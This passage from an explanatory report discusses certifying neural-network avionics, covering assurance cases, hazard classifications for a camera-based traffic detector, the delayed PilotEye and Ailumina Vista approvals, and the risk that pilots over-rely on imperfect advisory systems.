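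Confidence in a whole case is hard to calculate. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) notes that confidence is graded and that engineers can evaluate some properties more rigorously than others. Suppose an argument needs five claims and a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each. If the claims could only be false together, because of a shared flaw, the reviewer can be 95 per cent sure of the whole argument. If the doubts are independent, the figure is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, and if at most one claim can be false, it is 75 per cent. Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning*, propose a way to elicit such doubts from experts and calculate their effect on the whole argument, though the result still depends on how the experts arrived at their estimates.

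Auditors also lack a common standard for judging whether a case is good enough. Under DO-178C, auditors start from the same 71 objectives at level A, but in an assurance case each applicant chooses the claims, and two competent auditors could disagree about whether the evidence is enough. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) provides a shared notation and a step-by-step review process, but neither specifies how many test encounters a hazardous failure condition requires. Paul and colleagues leave engineers to write a plan with the rigour appropriate to each assurance level.

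Supporters of assurance cases reply that a common list can give false confidence. *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) compares certification with the simplified models that engineers use to analyse programs. Such a model is sound if everything verified on it is also true of the real program. The paper finds certification unsound in this sense because errors have remained after certification. It leaves open whether developers carried out the required activities too superficially or the objectives were inadequate.

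Neural networks are a clearer example because one unrelated picture can satisfy the structural-coverage objective for level A. An auditor with a checklist could mark that objective as met. In an assurance case, the developer would have to state what the coverage shows about the network's behaviour, and a reviewer could see that it shows almost nothing. That is a good reason to require an argument, but agreed minimum evidence is still needed. A developer could provide both by satisfying a fixed list and briefly arguing why each item matters for the product.

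### What authorities accept

For aircraft, an assurance case is currently a way to organise evidence and is not generally accepted as a substitute for objectives. Paul and colleagues report that the FAA and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties as a foundation for an alternative means of compliance, though their report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. In the report's approach, the developer uses the Overarching Properties for the network component and can certify the conventional software and hardware around it under either existing standards or the Overarching Properties.

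EASA's guidance consists of objectives, so a European applicant who writes an assurance case still has to address them. An applicant can propose such a case in an FAA issue paper or an EASA Certification Review Item, and the authority will judge it for that project. EASA initially refuses levels A and B, and the draft industry standard has a level C limit. A good argument does not by itself remove either restriction. Air traffic control already requires safety cases, so a developer there may need one as well as the evidence for the new standard.

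## Restricting the model to advisory functions: the first products

Even a good argument cannot justify using a trained model above level C, so developers have looked for functions that need only level C or D. A designer can lower the required level by giving the model less to do, just as an autopilot's level depends on its authority. If the model only offers information, the pilot can reject a wrong answer. The pilot can also fall back on the older equipment when the model stops working, provided that equipment stays on board.

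### A camera that points out traffic

Some gliders, balloons and drones carry no equipment that reports their position, so ordinary traffic-warning systems cannot detect them. Cima and colleagues assess a camera system that can detect them. It cuts each 12-megapixel picture into squares of 512 × 512 pixels, and a network draws a box around anything it identifies as an aircraft. Conventional software then links boxes from successive pictures into tracks. A single box creates a tentative track, which the system reports only once it is confirmed.

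The assessment covers two uses of the same system, both in daylight and above 300 feet. The system either shows traffic to a pilot or sends data to a flight computer that avoids traffic without human help.

| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Input to an autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The system stops working and gives a warning | Minor | Minor, or hazardous if another aircraft is on a collision course |
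| It stops without a warning, and no aircraft is on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| It stops without a warning, and an aircraft is on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| It gives wrong information, with a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| It gives wrong information without a warning, and no aircraft is on a collision course | Major | Catastrophic |
| It gives wrong information without a warning, and an aircraft is on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

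Having a pilot make the decision usually lowers a failure's severity by one or two classes, but the worst advisory failures are still hazardous. On an airliner, a hazardous failure condition requires level B, which machine learning cannot yet meet. On small aeroplanes, it requires level B in the heaviest class but only level C in the three lighter ones. The example in the assessment includes the heaviest class. EASA and Daedalean kept their assignment of levels confidential, so it is unclear how they handled that class.

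The warning is about as important as the pilot in limiting the effect of a failure. A pilott who knows that the camera has failed will search the sky without it, so a failure that triggers a warning is only minor. Conventional software can detect a dead camera or a frozen computer and warn the pilot. But it cannot warn about an aircraft that the network has overlooked, because it would have to find that aircraft itself.

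### Missed aircraft and false alerts

Most rows of the table describe a fault in the whole system, but a network's routine errors are smaller. It overlooks one aircraft or reports one that does not exist.

After a false alert, the pilot spends time searching for an aircraft that isn't there. Cima and colleagues suggest sending a magnified picture of each detection to the cockpit, so that the pilot can quickly recognise a false one, such as a cloud. False alerts are worse during take-off and landing, when the crew is busy and the camera may pick up traffic on the ground. The system therefore suppresses its output below 300 feet, and a failure to do so counts as major.

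When the model misses an aircraft, the pilot has no picture to check, because the display looks the same as it does when the sky is empty. Cima and colleagues say a miss may be the more critical error in this application. They also consider it harder to explain, because a close-up of an aircraft confirms a detection, but nothing comparable proves that a patch of sky is empty.

A single miss does not clearly belong to any one row, but it seems to fit best under wrong information without a warning, which is hazardous if the missed aircraft is on a collision course. Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft meets such traffic once in 1,000 flight hours. The airliner target for a hazardous condition is one in 10 million hours, so the network could miss only 1 in 10,000 of these aircraft. Showing that by testing would take 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. On the lightest aeroplanes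 the target is one in 100,000 hours, so the network could miss 1 in 100, and 300 such encounters would be enough. A decent network might pass the 300-encounter test but would be very unlikely to pass the 30,000-encounter test.

A developer could avoid this calculation by treating a miss as a limit of the system's performance instead of a failure, since nobody expects a camera to see everything. A pilot who gets no alert is also no worse off than before the camera was installed, as long as the pilot searches the sky as carefully as before. Cima and colleagues explicitly assume that the system does not make the crew less alert, and their major and hazardous ratings for unannounced failures depend on this assumption.

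### What the existing standards cover

At level D, where the system-level objectives treat a component as a black box, the existing standards are almost enough. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel showed this with a research network that recognises runway and taxiway signs. To move the system up to level C, they added a second, dissimilar network and extra controls on the data.

A second network does not protect against gaps in the data that both networks share, such as a lack of worn or snow-covered signs, so the data controls are at least as important. The sign reader was a case study, not a product, so it shows how developers could map their evidence to the objectives but not whether an authority would accept that evidence.

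The first commercial projects divide the work in much the same way. Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes* describes a neural network wrapped in layers of ordinary code and hardware. The company applies ARP4754 and ARP4761 to the system, DO-178C to the ordinary software and DO-254 to the programmable chip. It adds the W-shaped process for the network.

Its testers build hundreds of scenarios from industry standards for detecting and avoiding traffic. In one, the aircraft is at 8,000 feet and an intruder approaches at a similar height at 150 knots. The testers feed the equipment simulated video, or real video altered to match the scenario, and check how it responds under the worst conditions they can devise.

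### PilotEye and Ailumina Vista

PilotEye is a camera system that spots traffic for light aeroplanes. Daedalean supplies the neural network, and its partner Avidyne, an American maker of cockpit displays, supplies most of the hardware. The companies became partners in 2020, according to Aerospace Testing International, and Avidyne announced the product at an air show in July 2021 (Avidyne, 2021).

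In December 2021, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft type. EASA is validating the work at the same time. As the applicant, Avidyne supervises the project and is responsible for the hardware, except for Daedalean's chip design.

One camera faces ahead and two point to the sides, together covering 220 degrees. In May 2023, Aerospace Testing International reported that the system could detect a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aeroplane, at two miles, and a small drone at a few hundred yards. If two aeroplanes approach head-on at 120 knots each, detection at two miles gives the pilot about 26 seconds to react, while a pilot flying at 120 knots towards a drone hovering 300 yards ahead has less than five seconds.

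By then Daedalean had collected about 500 hours of video, with 1.2 million still images from 7,000 encounters with other aircraft. The number of encounters is the most informative of these figures.

Daedalean has also developed a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista. AIN's *AI and Sensors Set Boost Situational Awareness* (2025) reports that the company has applied to EASA for a supplemental type certificate and plans to install the system first on helicopters flown by the Brazilian operator Helisul. The system has reportedly flown more than 1,200 hours. Even with no failures, that record would support a claim of no better than one failure in 400 hours.

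The method looks much better on practicality. In an interview for *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, Bas Gouverneur, then Daedalean's chief executive, told Scerri (2025) that the system weighs 4.5 kilograms with a camera and uses 200 watts. A light aircraft can carry that, so the method does not require a network too small to be useful.

AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* reports that both versions are intended for level C and that each authority will validate the other's work.

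### The slipping approval date

In May 2023, Avidyne still hoped for approval that year, though its founder, Dan Schwinn, warned that the system's novelty might delay it. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* later gave the expected date as the end of 2024 or early 2025. By mid-2025, it had moved to the end of 2025. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. CAPA does not name the product, but PilotEye and Ailumina Vista both fit the description.

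By early October 2026, neither the companies nor the authorities appear to have announced an approval of either version, or a cancellation.

The authorities audit such a project four times, normally covering its plans, development, verification and final results. According to AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, the project had passed two audits, and the third was due to begin in the summer of 2025. The first two had taken three and a half years from the application, so the plan to finish the other two by December was ambitious.

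The best-documented cause of the delay is the novelty of the certification concepts. Gouverneur told AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, that nobody had begun testing them in practice before this project. He also said the FAA and EASA were watching each other's progress because they wanted to be aligned from the start. EASA's second Concept Paper and the FAA's roadmap did not appear until 2024, more than two years after Avidyne applied, so the companies were developing the product while the authorities were still deciding what to require.

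A later change of ownership may have contributed to the delay, but it cannot explain all of it, because the expected date had already slipped at least twice before the sale. The drone manufacturer Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean in August 2025 for about 225 million dollars, and AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) reports that Destinus would give priority to uncrewed aircraft. Aerospace Testing International reported in January 2026 that the sale was complete and that Gouverneur had moved to run Destinus's military programmes. Destinus (2026) says that Daedalean will continue to develop civil products, including pilot assistance.

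An experienced applicant with direct access to the people writing the rules has spent nearly five years on an advisory function without a public approval. None of this suggests that an authority found the network unsafe, but a smaller company would struggle to pay for such a long project.

### Other projects

AOPA wrote in October 2025 that no safety-critical AI had been certified for civil aviation. Schwinn said, however, that neural networks had already analysed engine data, though not in a critical application that has to respond in real time. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* likewise says that AI already supports many airline operations but is still confined to decision support.

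The agreed means of compliance for Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude adviser is a step short of an approved product.

Merlin is trying to build a much more ambitious system, which would fly the whole aircraft from take-off to landing and use a trained model to process language. Merlin (2026) reports that this system has reached the third audit stage, and that the company has concluded an issue paper on how to certify the language processing. The announcement was about a certificate from New Zealand's aviation authority, which allows Merlin's engineers to approve certain design changes but does not approve the flight system.

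MITRE, an American research organisation, has used FAA funding to develop a digital copilot with an even smaller role than PilotEye's. It runs on a portable device, listens to radio calls and gives the pilot reminders. If a controller asks the pilot to report three miles from the airport, it finds that point on the map and prompts the pilot when the aircraft gets there. It can also point out worsening weather ahead, but it will not recommend a different route. Foreflight, which makes apps for pilots, has adopted some of MITRE's features, though it is unclear whether these include any trained model.

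This reminder is easier to assure than a traffic detector. The pilot has also heard the instruction, and if they remember it, they lose nothing when the reminder fails to appear. If a traffic detector misses a glider, the pilot may not have seen it either.

### Whether the pilot catches the errors

All these designs rely on a person to notice when the model is wrong. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people did a simulated flight task, some with a computerised aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid were worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid did not point out, and followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

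A laboratory task differs greatly from work in a real cockpit, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the two kinds of error correspond closely to a missed aircraft and a misleading alert. A pilot looking for a glider is also in a weaker position than the participants, who could check the aid against reliable instruments. The pilot may have only the view through the windscreen.

Descriptions of these products could add to the risk by giving pilots who believe them a sensible reason to look outside less often, which the safety assessment assumes they will not do. AOPA's article introduces PilotEye as scanning "more accurately and efficiently than you ever could", and AIN describes a system that sees farther and better than a pilot.

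Display design can reduce the problem a little, though not for aircraft that the display does not show at all. Cima and colleagues require different symbols for traffic found by the camera and traffic reported by conventional equipment, so that pilots can tell the two apart and learn to trust them to different degrees.

A developer could test the assumption directly by having pilots fly a simulator with and without the system, which would fail to report some of the conflicting aircraft. If pilots find fewer of those aircraft when the system is on, the system has weakened their look-out, and the safety assessment should use the lower detection rate. The pilots would need to have used the system long enough to be comfortable with it, since people are likely to be more careful with unfamiliar equipment.

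### When an imperfect adviser still helps

But pilots already miss other aircraft, so an advisory system can reduce risk without being perfect. To illustrate when this works, suppose a pilot alone misses 20 out of 100 aircraft on a collision course.

| Aircraft the network overlooks, out of 100 | Both overlook, with an unchanged look-out | Both overlook, if the pilot now overlooks 80 out of 100 | Overlooked if the pilot stops looking |
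|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 30 | 6 | 24 | 30 |

The second and third columns assume that the network's misses are independent of the pilot's. The last column, which is the worst case, does not depend on that assumption. If the network misses fewer aircraft than the unaided pilot did, even complete reliance on it is safer than flying without it, provided the pilot acts on every correct alert. If it misses more, enough reliance makes the flight more dangerous than it was without the network.

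In 2023, Aerospace Testing International wrote that algorithms like Daedalean's were about as reliable as human observation. At that level of reliability, the system would help a careful pilot but not one who relied on it completely.

The comparison also has to hold in each condition. A network that misses 10 in 100 on average may miss 60 in 100 against low sun. In that condition, a pilot who has stopped looking would be much worse off than one who never had the system. AOPA notes that PilotEye's performance declines as visibility does, and that Daedalean is working on infrared cameras to help. Until those cameras are available, the pilot needs to know when to stop relying on the system, which is another reason the warning has to work.

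False alerts weaken the argument too. If a real conflict occurs once in 1,000 hours and a false alert once in 10 hours, the pilot will get about 100 false alerts for every real one, and may respond slowly to the real one.

Even so, the argument for imperfect advice is strong for light aircraft. The FAA accepted lower assurance levels for their displays on similar reasoning, which could well hold for a camera that finds gliders. But an applicant would have to show this with measured miss rates and realistic pilots, because a failure-condition assessment covers the effects of the system's failures and gives no credit for the accidents the system prevents.

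The benefit also creates pressure to expand the system's role. Avidyne intends eventually to couple PilotEye to an autopilot so that the aircraft can avoid traffic automatically. That would move the system towards the right-hand column of the hazard table, where misleading information is catastrophic, partly because the system could command a dive close to the ground. Daedalean says that going from level C to level A requires more verification but no change to the implementation steps. This is broadly right for the ordinary code around the network, but nobody has yet agreed what additional verification the network itself would need.
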